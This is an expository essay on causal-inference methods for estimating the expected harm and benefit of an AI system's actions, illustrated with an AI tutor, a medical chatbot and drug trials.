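# Estimating the Expected Harm and Expected Benefit of an AI System's Actions

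## Actions, outcomes and what would have happened otherwise

The expected harm of an AI system's action is the average amount by which it leaves people worse off than some default action would have, counting zero for everyone it does not make worse off. The expected benefit is the average amount by which it leaves people better off than the default would have, counting zero for everyone else. Both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so estimating them is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes formal definitions of both for AI systems. The underlying methods are older and come mostly from medicine, economics and social policy.

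Suppose a student using a homework app gets stuck on an algebra problem, and the app's AI tutor gives her either a hint or a full worked solution. The tutor's choice is the action. The context is everything about the student and her situation that is already settled when the tutor chooses, such as how much algebra she has had and how late at night it is. The outcome is her score, out of 100, on a test the following week. Her utility is a number for how good things turn out for her, and here it equals her score to keep the arithmetic short. In the general setup of Richens and colleagues, utility can also depend on the action and the context. For example, a student may resent being handed the answer even if she passes. The utility is the user's, and the tutor may be built to maximise something else, such as time spent in the app.

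The estimated effect of an action depends on when the outcome is measured. In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine two analysts with the same trial of antibiotics for elderly plague patients. One counts deaths within one year and finds that the drug cuts them by 95%. The other counts deaths within a hundred years and finds no effect. Giving a student a worked solution could likewise raise their score next week and lower their score in June.

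### Potential outcomes and average effects

Before the system acts, each student has two possible scores, the one she would get after a hint, written Y(0), and the one she would get after a solution, written Y(1). Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and both are defined whichever action the system takes. The effect of the solution on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). This effect is defined only relative to a specified alternative, because a solution may raise her score compared with no response but lower it compared with a good hint.

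Nobody can observe both the score a student gets after reading the solution and the score the same student would have got without reading it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples was a fourth-grader who spends a year on one of two arithmetic programmes, whose test result under the other programme can never be observed. He contrasted this with a light switch, where most people would say they can observe both outcomes by flicking it up and down. But that assumes the room has not changed between flicks, and the equivalent assumption is plainly false for a student who has just read the solution.

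Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over the whole population. The average effect within a context x is the mean over only the people in that context, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. The table below uses invented scores for eight students, four new to algebra and four experienced. It lists both potential outcomes for every student, which no real dataset could do.

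| Student | Context | Score after a hint | Score after a solution | Effect | Coin chooses | Score on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | 50 | 70 | +20 | Solution | 70 |
| B | New | 60 | 70 | +10 | Hint | 60 |
| C | New | 40 | 60 | +20 | Hint | 40 |
| D | New | 50 | 60 | +10 | Solution | 60 |
| E | Experienced | 80 | 70 | −10 | Solution | 70 |
| F | Experienced | 90 | 80 | −10 | Hint | 90 |
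| G | Experienced | 70 | 70 | 0 | Hint | 70 |
| H | Experienced | 80 | 80 | 0 | Solution | 80 |

The effect column averages +5 overall, +15 among new students and −5 among experienced ones. A real analyst would see only the context and the last two columns. The four students who got a solution scored 70 on average and the four who got a hint scored 65, so the recorded gap of 5 points matches the true average effect. The recorded averages for solution and hint are 65 and 50 among new students, and 75 and 80 among experienced ones, so the gaps within each context are also correct.

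This works for two reasons. First, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so one group of students can supply the mean of Y(1) and another the mean of Y(0). Second, because a coin flip assigned the students to groups, neither group was expected to be stronger at the start. Hernán and Robins illustrate the second reason with a thought experiment in which the research assistants misread their instructions and treat the wrong group. The expected result would be the same.

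The exact match in the table is luck, though. If the coin had picked A, B, E and F for the solution, the gap would have been 12.5 points. With thousands of students, such chance differences mostly cancel out. Online platforms have that many students and routinely run experiments of this kind, called A/B tests. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) starts from this setting.

An average effect can also hide large differences between individuals. In the table, the solution adds 5 points on average but lowers the results for E and F by 10 points each. The textbook gives a starker example, a fictional family of 20 in which 10 people would die if all had a heart transplant and 10 would die if none did. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant kills 6 people who would have lived and saves 6 who would have died. An experiment can show that the average effect is zero, but on its own it usually can't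 show how many people the transplant killed or saved.

### Conditions for estimating an average effect

Often the only available data are logs from a system already in use, not results from an experiment. Suppose a large population of students is half new and half experienced, with the same average scores as in the table. The app shows solutions to 90% of the new students and 10% of the experienced ones, and hints to the rest. The students who saw a solution are mostly new, and they average 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 75 = 66. Those who got a hint average 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 80 = 77. Solutions therefore appear to lower scores by 11 points, although they actually raise the average score by 5.

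The repair is to compare like with like. The analyst takes the gap within each context and weights it by that context's share of the population:

average effect = Σₓ P(x) × { E[Y | solution, x] − E[Y | hint, x] }

Here that gives ½ × 15 + ½ × (−5) = 5. Epidemiologists call this standardisation. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review article with the same title as the textbook, sets out the assumptions that justify standardisation.

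The first assumption is that, once the analyst has accounted for the recorded context, nothing unrecorded influences both what the system did and how the student scored. If the logs had not recorded who was new to algebra, the analyst would have been left with the false figure of −11, and data on ten million more students would not have corrected it. In a real app, the unrecorded cause might be panic, because frightened students demand the full answer the night before a test and would have scored badly anyway. Hernán and Robins point out that no check on the data can rule out such a cause, because the check would need each student's score under the action that student did not get.

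An AI system has an advantage over a doctor here, because its operator can in principle store every input on which the choice depended. But a long conversation almost never recurs word for word, which creates a problem for the second assumption, that every action is possible in every context. If the app never shows solutions to students under thirteen, its logs contain no data on how solutions affect them, and the formula above is missing a value. A system that always takes the action with the highest predicted score creates this problem in every context. An analyst can at least look for missing actions in the data, which isn't possible with hidden causes.

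Third, there must be no spillover, meaning that one person's outcome must not depend on what the system does for somebody else. This assumption fails if students paste the solution into a group chat, or if their teacher grades on a curve. Without it, notation that gives each person only two potential outcomes no longer works. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, note that among N people each has 2ᴺ potential outcomes, one for every way of assigning the two actions to everyone. In a class of 20, that is over a million for each student. This is probably the hardest of the three assumptions to satisfy for a system with many users, since the results of a trial on 1% of them may be a poor guide to the effects of a launch to all.

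A randomised experiment secures the first two conditions by design, provided that participants stay to the end and follow their assignment. It does not secure the third, or guarantee that the action is the same each time, which the textbook treats as a separate requirement. The textbook gives the example of two surgical trials with identical protocols and patients. Almost nobody dies in the trial that sends the riskiest patients to the most experienced surgeons, while many die in the trial that ignores experience. The action "shows a worked solution" is at least as loosely defined when a language model writes a new solution for each student and the company updates the model halfway through the trial. The trial then estimates the effect of whatever mixture of solutions the students saw.

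### Causal models and the three-step calculation

None of this says what the solution did for one particular student. To answer that, the analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable comes about. One equation is enough for the new students:

Y = 50 + 15a + N

Here a is 1 for a solution and 0 for a hint. N is a noise term that averages zero and stands for everything else that affects the score, such as sleep, nerves or a lucky choice of questions. This is a causal model because we also claim that the equation still holds when someone sets a directly, whereas an ordinary regression formula would only summarise past data.

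Suppose Maya, who is new to algebra, saw a solution and scored 58. What would she have scored if she had seen a hint instead? *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for answering such questions in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise from what happened. If 58 = 50 + 15 + N, then N = −7. Maya did 7 points worse than the average new student who saw a solution.
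2. Change the action. Set a to 0 and leave everything else alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. The score is 50 + 0 − 7 = 43.

So the solution gained her 15 points. The calculation assumes the same bad luck in the imagined world as in the real one, an assumption that *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) makes explicit. Often the evidence is consistent with more than one value of the noise. The first step then gives a range of possible values with their probabilities, and the answer is also a probability.

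The weak point of the procedure is the equation. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) states that the analyst must have the model and be able to recover the noise from it. The equation above makes a solution worth exactly 15 points to every new student, but in the table some students gained 10 points and others gained 20.

In a rival model, a student scores 50 + N after a hint and 65 − N after a solution. N might be stubbornness, which helps with hints but leads students to skim worked answers. If the noise is symmetric around zero, both models predict the same distribution of scores in each arm of any experiment. But in the rival model, Maya's 58 means that N = 7, so she would have scored 57 after a hint, and the solution gained her only one point. Hardt and Recht (2021) warn in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that such counterfactual estimates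 depend on how the noise enters the model.

We can ask three different questions about the tutor, which Wu and Wang label seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing is the question of how students who got solutions scored compared with those who got hints, and in the logs they scored 11 points lower. Doing is the question of how the average would change if the system gave everyone a solution instead of a hint, and it would rise by 5 points. Imagining is the question of what Maya, who scored 58, would have scored otherwise. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that a counterfactual needs all three steps, while observing leaves out the second and intervening leaves out the first.

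A choice can make no difference on average even when choosing otherwise would have changed the outcome in a particular case. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and the player calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads is exactly as good as calling tails, so the choice has no effect on average winnings. But on this flip, calling tails would have won the player $10,000, because the coin came down tails and (on the usual assumption) would have done so whatever the player said.

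Pearl points out that a trial can estimate how many patients recover with a drug and how many recover without it, but cannot directly measure the share of recovered patients who owe their recovery to the drug. That would require observing the same illness in the same patient both with and without treatment, which is impossible. Whether an action harmed someone, on the definition that Richens and colleagues formalise, also depends on what would have happened to that person otherwise.

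## The harm and benefit of an action

Philosophers call that definition the counterfactual comparative account of harm. An action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not done it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it "probably the most widely held account" but argues against it. Better and worse off here mean on balance, so if you save someone's life and break their leg in the process, you have probably benefited them. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, state the account in degrees, so that an event is harmful to the extent that the person would have been better off without it. Estimating expected harm requires this graded version, because an expectation is an average of amounts.

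The counterfactual comparative account has odd consequences in some cases. Suppose a punch breaks your nose, but if it hadn't landed, someone would have injured you worse with a baseball bat. On this account the punch benefited you, which many people would find plainly false. Carlson's darts example is a bigger problem for anyone choosing between actions. You win $1,000 for hitting one board, $1,200 for hitting a ring around it that is too thin to aim at, and $100 for hitting a second board. Suppose you would have hit the ring if you hadn't hit the first board, and would have missed everything if you hadn't hit the second. Then hitting the first board harms you and hitting the second benefits you, even though you have no reason to aim at the second.

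In the formal version by Richens and colleagues, the analyst names one default action and compares every option with it. If the default is not throwing, hitting the first board benefits you by $1,000 and hitting the second by $100, which ranks them correctly. (Carlson argues, more tentatively, that naming the alternative doesn't fix the account in general, and choosing the default raises further problems.) For cases like the punch, Richens and colleagues offer a variant that follows only some of the causal paths from action to outcome. In their example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have robbed him. If we hold fixed the fact that Eve robbed nobody, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not robbed him, so Alice harmed him directly.

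### Harm after the outcome, and harm beforehand

Suppose the system has acted and we have seen the result. The harm and benefit of the action are then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

b(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y*)}

Here a is the action the system took, x is the context and y is the outcome we saw. The default action is ā, and Y(ā) is the outcome the same person would have had under it. We don't know that outcome, so y* stands for each value it might have taken, and the sum runs over all of them. The three-step calculation in a causal model gives P, the probability of each value given everything we saw. U is the person's utility. The max replaces negative numbers with zero, so a possible outcome adds to the harm only if the default would have left the person better off.

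Maya scored 58 after a solution, and the default is a hint. In the first of the two models above, she would have scored 43 after a hint, so the solution benefited her by 15 points and harmed her by zero. If we are less sure, and think her score after a hint was equally likely to have been 43 or 68, the harm is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, and the benefit is ½ × 15 + ½ × 0 = 7.5. Both numbers are positive because we don't know whether the solution harmed or benefited her, not because it did both. The formula subtracts and cuts off at zero before it averages, and this order matters. If we had averaged the two possible scores first, to 55.5, we would have found a benefit of 2.5 and no harm.

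This treatment of uncertainty assumes that there is a fact about what Maya would have scored and that we just don't know it. Some philosophers doubt that there is such a fact. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. Peet and Pitcovski raise a related difficulty based on the idea that physical processes are chancy. The difficulty doesn't arise in a causal model, but only because the model's equations and noise term fix one outcome for each action.

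Before the system acts, we don't know y either, so we average over it as well:

E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) × h(a, x, y)

The sum now runs over y, and expected benefit has the same form with b in place of h. If there are no hidden causes, expected harm is the average of max{0, U(ā, x, Y(ā)) − U(a, x, Y(a))} over everyone in the context. We can calculate this for the eight students in the earlier table because it lists both scores. E and F each score 10 points lower with a solution than with a hint, so expected harm is 20/8 = 2.5 points. A, B, C and D score a total of 60 points higher with a solution, so expected benefit is 60/8 = 7.5 points.

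### Why benefit minus harm equals the average effect

The difference between those two figures is 5, which is also the average effect of a solution. This always happens, and the proof is short. For one person, let D be her utility under the action minus her utility under the default. Any number can be split into a positive part and a negative part:

D = max(0, D) − max(0, −D)

If D is 10, this reads 10 = 10 − 0, and if D is −10, it reads −10 = 0 − 10. The first term is the benefit to her and the second is the harm. Now take the mean over everyone in context x:

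E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[D | x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]

The last step replaces the average of the differences with the difference of the averages, as before. It also requires that there be no hidden causes, which Richens and colleagues assume throughout.

They call the result the harm-benefit trade-off. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, credit the much older version for outcomes with only two values to Greenland and Robins in 1986. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, note that the theorem extends that version to more general outcomes and utilities.

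The right-hand side depends only on two averages, which a randomised experiment can estimate. Each term on the left depends on the joint distribution of outcomes, meaning how each student's score after a hint pairs with the same student's score after a solution. An average effect of 5 points is compatible with a benefit of 5 and no harm, with the 7.5 and 2.5 in the table, or with a benefit of 25 and a harm of 20, because adding the same amount to both doesn't change the difference. An analyst who knows the average effect and can work out the expected harm can add them to get the expected benefit.

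### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an imaginary disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Utility is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who dies, and the default action is no treatment.

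Their causal model gives each patient three independent traits. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. After treatment 1, a patient dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. After treatment 2, she dies if she is allergic, which also has probability 0.2. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%, compared with 50% without treatment, so each has an average effect of 0.3.

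A treatment harms a patient if she would have recovered without it and dies with it. Treatment 1 harms no one, because robust patients survive it, so its expected harm is 0. It benefits patients who are neither robust nor resistant, so its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It benefits patients who are neither, so its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For both treatments, expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3. The table shows what happens to 100 patients.

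| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

A hospital sees the same totals under either treatment, 80 recoveries and 20 deaths. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors still systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment.

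We can also apply the harm formula once the outcome is known. If a patient dies after treatment 2, the probability that she would have recovered without it is 0.5 (10 of the 20 deaths), so the harm is 0.5. The harm is zero for a death after treatment 1. For treatment 2, multiplying 0.5 by the 0.2 probability of dying gives the expected harm of 0.1.

The harm of 0.1 assumes that allergy is independent of robustness, but the description of the treatments doesn't say whether it is. If every allergic patient were robust, then out of every 100 patients, treatment 2 would kill 20 who would have lived without it and save 50 who would have died, so harm would be 0.2 and benefit 0.5. If no allergic patient were robust, harm would be 0 and benefit 0.3, the same as for treatment 1. The recovery rates are the same in all three cases.

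Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 1 does less harm, but they calculate that it harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. They compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, 80% would have survived treatment 2, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. They attribute all the deaths after treatment 2 to the treatment, because it killed those patients before the disease could.

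### Probability of harm

When patients can only live or die, expected harm equals the probability of harm. The two differ when losses vary in size. Suppose one AI tutor causes 10 in every 100 students to lose one point each, while another causes one in every 100 to lose 50 points. The probability of harm is 10% for the first tutor and 1% for the second, but expected harm is 0.1 points for the first and 0.5 for the second.

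Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define both quantities and call them the harm rate and the harm value. Much of the literature deals only with the probability. Kallus calls it the fraction negatively affected, and his examples have two-valued outcomes, such as whether a user is still on an online platform next quarter. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), which studies AI systems that give an expert a shortlist of answers, also treats harm as two-valued. Harm is 1 if the expert would have been right unaided but is wrong with the system, and 0 otherwise. That makes sense if every mistake is equally bad, but not if the expert is a doctor and some misdiagnoses are fatal, because the probability of harm doesn't reflect its severity.

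### Counts of bad outcomes

It is much easier to count bad outcomes than to estimate either quantity. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for example, analyses 1,901 AI incidents. Its coding rules cover which act of the system the harm occurred through, and whether anyone stood between that act and the people affected. Tracing a bad outcome to an act is only part of estimating expected harm, which also depends on how those people would have fared under the default action.

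Suppose the tutor gives 1,000 students worked solutions and 200 of them fail next week's test. Of those 200, 180 would have got the same score after a hint, and the other 20 lost 10 points each. Another 100 students passed with 75 but would have scored 90 after a hint. Nobody else lost anything. The total loss is 20 × 10 + 100 × 15 = 1,700 points, or 1.7 per student, and only 200 of those points were lost by students who failed. Counting failures therefore includes 180 students whom the tutor didn't harm and misses the 100 who each lost the most. Those 100 have no reason to complain, because they don't know they would have scored 90.

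Comparing the failure rate with the rate under the default action solves part of this problem, because failures that would have happened anyway cancel out. But the result is a net figure, which hides the harm. Treatment 2 cuts deaths from 50 to 20 in every 100 patients, a net fall of 30, because it saves 40 patients and kills 10. A log of deaths after treatment 2 hides the benefit instead, because it doesn't record the 40 patients saved.

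### Variance of outcomes

Financial measures of risk often use variance, which is how widely outcomes spread around their average. Richens and colleagues give an example in which Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. The trade therefore has an expected harm of zero and an expected benefit of $10, even though the variance is as high as before and Alice may still lose money.

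The assistant can also cancel the investment and return the $80. This removes all the variance, but Alice would probably have received more than $80 otherwise. With these numbers, the expected harm of cancelling is about $51 and the expected benefit is about $31, a net loss of $20. Variance does not distinguish a loss that the assistant caused from one that the market would have caused anyway.

Harm depends on how much the difference between the two outcomes varies from case to case. In the clever trade, the difference is constant. Li and colleagues point out that when the difference varies a lot, an action that is better on average can still have a high harm rate.

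### Interventionist harm

Sarvet and Stensrud give a definition of harm that never compares two outcomes in the same person. They call it interventionist harm, and in the notation used here an action causes it when

E[U | a, x] < E[U | ā, x]

In words, people in this context do worse on average under the action than under the default. The context is the person's "relevant features", roughly the things measured beforehand for which the investigator knows which action is better on average. An experiment can provide both averages, which is much of the definition's appeal.

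By the harm-benefit decomposition, the inequality holds exactly when expected harm exceeds expected benefit. So wherever there is interventionist harm, there is some expected harm too. But there can be expected harm without interventionist harm, and Mueller and Pearl (2022) give a simple case in *Personalized Decision Making*. In a trial, 10% of patients die on the drug and 10% die on the placebo. The drug might do nothing to anyone, or it might save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. There is no interventionist harm in either case, but expected harm is zero in the first and 0.1 in the second. Mueller and Pearl add that if the drug also relieved pain, everyone would welcome it in the first case, but in the second it would deter anyone who didn't urgently need the relief.

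The same thing can happen with graded outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and score their outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side-effects). Without treatment, a sixth of the patients die and the rest stay at 4, with latent disease. On strong antibiotics, half end up at 2, with a highly drug-resistant infection, and half at 5, cured but with side-effects. The average is 3.5 either way, so the antibiotics cause no interventionist harm. But between a third and half of all patients fall to 2 on the antibiotics and would have stayed at 4 without them. Expected harm is therefore between ⅔ and 1, and expected benefit is equally large.

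An action can also cause interventionist harm to people who lose nothing. Solutions lower the average score of the four experienced students by 5 points, so showing a solution to any of them causes interventionist harm, even to G and H, whose scores don't change. If the app doesn't know who is experienced, interventionist harm depends on the average for all eight students, which solutions raise by 5 points. Showing a solution then causes no interventionist harm to anyone, although E and F still lose 10 points each.

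## What the action is compared with

Every figure for harm so far has depended on a default action that somebody chose. The default was a hint for the tutor and no treatment for the two treatments. A different default would give a different figure, even if the system did the same thing to the same people with the same results.

Suppose 100 people with back pain ask a chatbot what to do, and it tells them all to take ibuprofen for a week and keep moving. Seventy have only a strained muscle. Another 20 have a strained muscle and a stomach ulcer, which ibuprofen makes worse. The other 10 have a kidney infection. The table gives invented health scores, out of 100, for each group a month later. Each row shows the groups' scores under one response, then the score for the chatbot's advice if that response is the default.

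| Response | Strain (70 people) | Strain and ulcer (20) | Kidney infection (10) | Chatbot's expected harm | Chatbot's expected benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's advice | 90 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer | 80 | 70 | 40 | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Web search | 85 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| Clinician | 85 | 80 | 90 | 8 | 3.5 | −4.5 |
| Previous model | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
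| Best available answer | 90 | 80 | 80 | 7 | 0 | −7 |

If the default is no answer, the 20 people with ulcers lose 10 points each, so expected harm is 200/100 = 2. If the default is a web search, those 20 lose nothing, but the 10 with infections are harmed, because a search would have shown them a warning about fever. So the default affects who counts as harmed as well as how much harm there is. If the default is the previous model, which recommended a higher dose, the chatbot harms nobody. No chatbot can benefit anyone compared with the best available answer, because it can't give a better one.

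Richens and colleagues also allow the default to be a policy that picks between actions at random. If half the users would otherwise have searched the web and half would have done nothing, and this split is the same whatever was wrong with them, the expected harm is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The expected benefit is 5.75.

Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question and point out that the wording often implies one. Suppose a patient with the imaginary disease gets no treatment and dies. If clinical guidelines required her doctor to give treatment 1, that treatment is the default. It would have given her a 60% chance of surviving, so the harm of not treating her is 0.6. If a passer-by with no duty of care left her untreated, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

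### Failing to give a gift

Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on the plain counterfactual comparative account she has harmed him. Most people would say she only failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues reply that Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, so the default is that she keeps the clubs. She did keep them, so her action is compared with itself and the harm is zero. If Alice were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and keeping them would harm him.

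This gives sensible answers, but they come from a judgement about what Alice owes Bob, which the analyst makes before calculating anything. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes a similar point about tipping. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The two cases differ only in custom, since the causes and the sums of money are the same.

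Whether a chatbot's refusal to answer counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. A chatbot that refuses to answer every medical question harms nobody if the default is no answer. But if a clinic has bought it to advise patients out of hours, the default is arguably a competent answer, and a refusal can do a lot of harm.

### A theft that forestalls another theft

Choosing a different default doesn't solve the earlier case, in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. If Alice had left Bob alone, which is the obvious default, Eve would have taken the clubs and he would be no better off. Philosophers call this preemption. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) notes that many regard it as the most important challenge to the counterfactual comparative account.

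Richens and colleagues deal with this by using path-specific harm, the variant described earlier. Alice's robbery affects Bob along two paths, since it takes his clubs and also stops Eve from taking them. The analyst chooses which paths to count.

Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob, E be 1 if Eve robs him, and B be 1 if he still has his clubs. Bob's utility is B, and the equations are

E = 1 − A

B = (1 − A)(1 − E)

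In reality A = 1, so E = 0 and B = 0. The harm then depends on which routes we count:

- **Total harm:** Set A to 0 and recompute everything. Eve now robs Bob, so E = 1 and B = 0. The harm is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0.
- **Direct harm:** Set A to 0 in the equation for B, but leave E at 0. Now B = 1, and the harm is max{0, 1 − 0} = 1.

The procedure is the same in longer models. Variables respond to the default action along the routes we count, and to the real action along all the others. The method also has more ordinary uses, such as in drug trials. If the untreated patients get extra care, we can isolate the drug's own effect by leaving out the route through that care.

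Philosophers disagree about whether cases like this one refute the counterfactual account. Hanna (2016) defends the account in *Harm*, while *The preemption problem* argues that all attempts to defend it have failed.

### A lesser injury that prevents a greater one

Richens and colleagues tell two stories with the same structure. In one, Bob has $2 and Eve is about to steal all of it. Alice, a less capable thief, steals $1 first, which puts Bob on his guard, so Eve gives up. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, so she shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly.

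If we score Bob's outcome as 2 when both women leave him alone, 1 when Alice acts and 0 when Eve does, the two stories have identical equations. If Alice had done nothing, Eve would have acted and Bob's score would have been 0, so Alice's total harm is 0 and her total benefit is 1. If Alice had done nothing and we also keep Eve from acting, as in the robbery of the golf clubs, Bob's score would have been 2, so Alice's direct harm is 1.

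Richens and colleagues think the direct harm is the right figure for the theft and the total harm is the right one for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to keep Eve from torturing him. This matches most people's intuitions. But the model is the same in both stories, so an analyst can't tell from it which figure to report. The choice depends on Alice's reason for acting, which the model doesn't include.

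Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of routes lets the modeller tailor the result, and they ask for a more principled way of choosing. Richens and colleagues answer that the standard analysis of direct and indirect effects leaves the same choice to the analyst. This answer works well for studying how a drug works, but less well when a company is using the method to determine whether its own product hurt someone.

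### Bounding path-specific harm from data

A chatbot can harm people by more than one route. It might tell someone to take the wrong dose, or it might reassure them so well that they cancel a doctor's appointment. We usually don't know the equations for a population of users, as we do in the story of the two thieves. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) works out what can be learned about each route from data without knowing the equations.

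They call the variable in the middle of the indirect route the mediator, M. In the chatbot example it would be whether the user sees a doctor. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome a person would have under the action if the mediator took the value it would have had under the default. The shares of people harmed are then

direct: P{ Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0)) }

indirect: P{ Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0)) }

total: P{ Y(1, M(1)) < Y(0, M(0)) }

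These probabilities of harm don't add up to the probability that the whole action causes harm. Suppose that for half the population, the direct route lowers the outcome from 1 to 0 and the indirect route brings it back to 1. For the other half, the direct route raises the outcome from 0 to 1 and the indirect route lowers it back to 0. Each route harms 50% of people, but the action as a whole harms nobody.

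Yan and colleagues define direct harm with the mediator held at its value under the default, whereas Richens and colleagues hold it at its actual value. In the robbery example, Eve would have robbed Bob if Alice had left him alone. With Eve's robbery held fixed, Bob loses his clubs whatever Alice does, so she does no direct harm under Yan and colleagues' definition. She does under the definition from Richens and colleagues.

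To estimate the three shares, Yan and colleagues assume that the recorded background variables account for anything that influences both the action and what follows it, or both the mediator and the outcome. The data then determine how each of the outcomes above is distributed but not how they pair up in the same people, so the shares can only be bounded. For example, if 60% of people would score 50 or less under the action and only 35% would under the default, then at least 25% must be worse off under the action. Yan and colleagues find the score with the widest gap separately for people with different recorded characteristics, then average the results, which gives a narrower range than treating everyone as one group.

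One test of the method used simulated data in which the right answers are known. The action improves the average outcome both directly and indirectly, yet it makes 41% of people worse off directly, 22% indirectly and 22% overall. Even with exact knowledge of all the distributions, one could only place the share made worse off directly between 22% and 45%, and the share made worse off indirectly between about 18% and 80%.

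The real example is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen low-income families vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. The mediator is how poor people's neighbourhoods were and how long they lived there, and the outcome is a score for adults' psychological distress. Earlier research found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average.

| Route | Share of adults made worse off | Range allowing for sampling error |
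|---|---|---|
| Direct | 31.9% to 45.9% | 27.4% to 54.2% |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4.2% to 93.5% | 0% to 96.9% |
| Total | 33.7% to 48.2% | 31.0% to 51.7% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the offer harmed at least 27% of participants by the direct route, meaning in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty. That is a striking figure for a programme with a good average result, but I'd want more support for it because it depends on the method of estimation. A simpler method, which was generally more biased in the simulations, gave a range of 12.2% to 61.5% for the direct route from the same data. The experiment randomised the vouchers but not the neighbourhoods people ended up in, so the split between routes also depends on the assumption about background variables. A person counts as harmed if their distress score is worse by any amount. The range for the indirect route is so wide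 that it is almost uninformative.

### A definition with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues drop the default action and use a default utility instead, a level of wellbeing below which a person can count as harmed. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** The person's utility is below the default utility, d.
- **H2:** The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

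They add a third condition, H3, for what they call strict harm. H3 requires that the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

H2 uses the word "caused" in the sense of Halpern's theory of actual causation. An action caused an outcome if choosing the alternative would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. In the case of the two thieves, we can hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob Bob, so Alice caused his loss. With this definition, the analyst can handle preemption without choosing a route.

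In their later work on quantities, Beckers and colleagues measure harm as

max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)}

where o is the real outcome and o′ is the outcome it is contrasted with. They use whichever alternative makes the figure largest. Suppose a waiter can expect a 20% tip on a $100 bill, but the diner has only $5 in cash and the restaurant takes no other kind of tip. Leaving $5 does no harm, because the diner can't do better. Leaving $1 harms the waiter by the missing $4.

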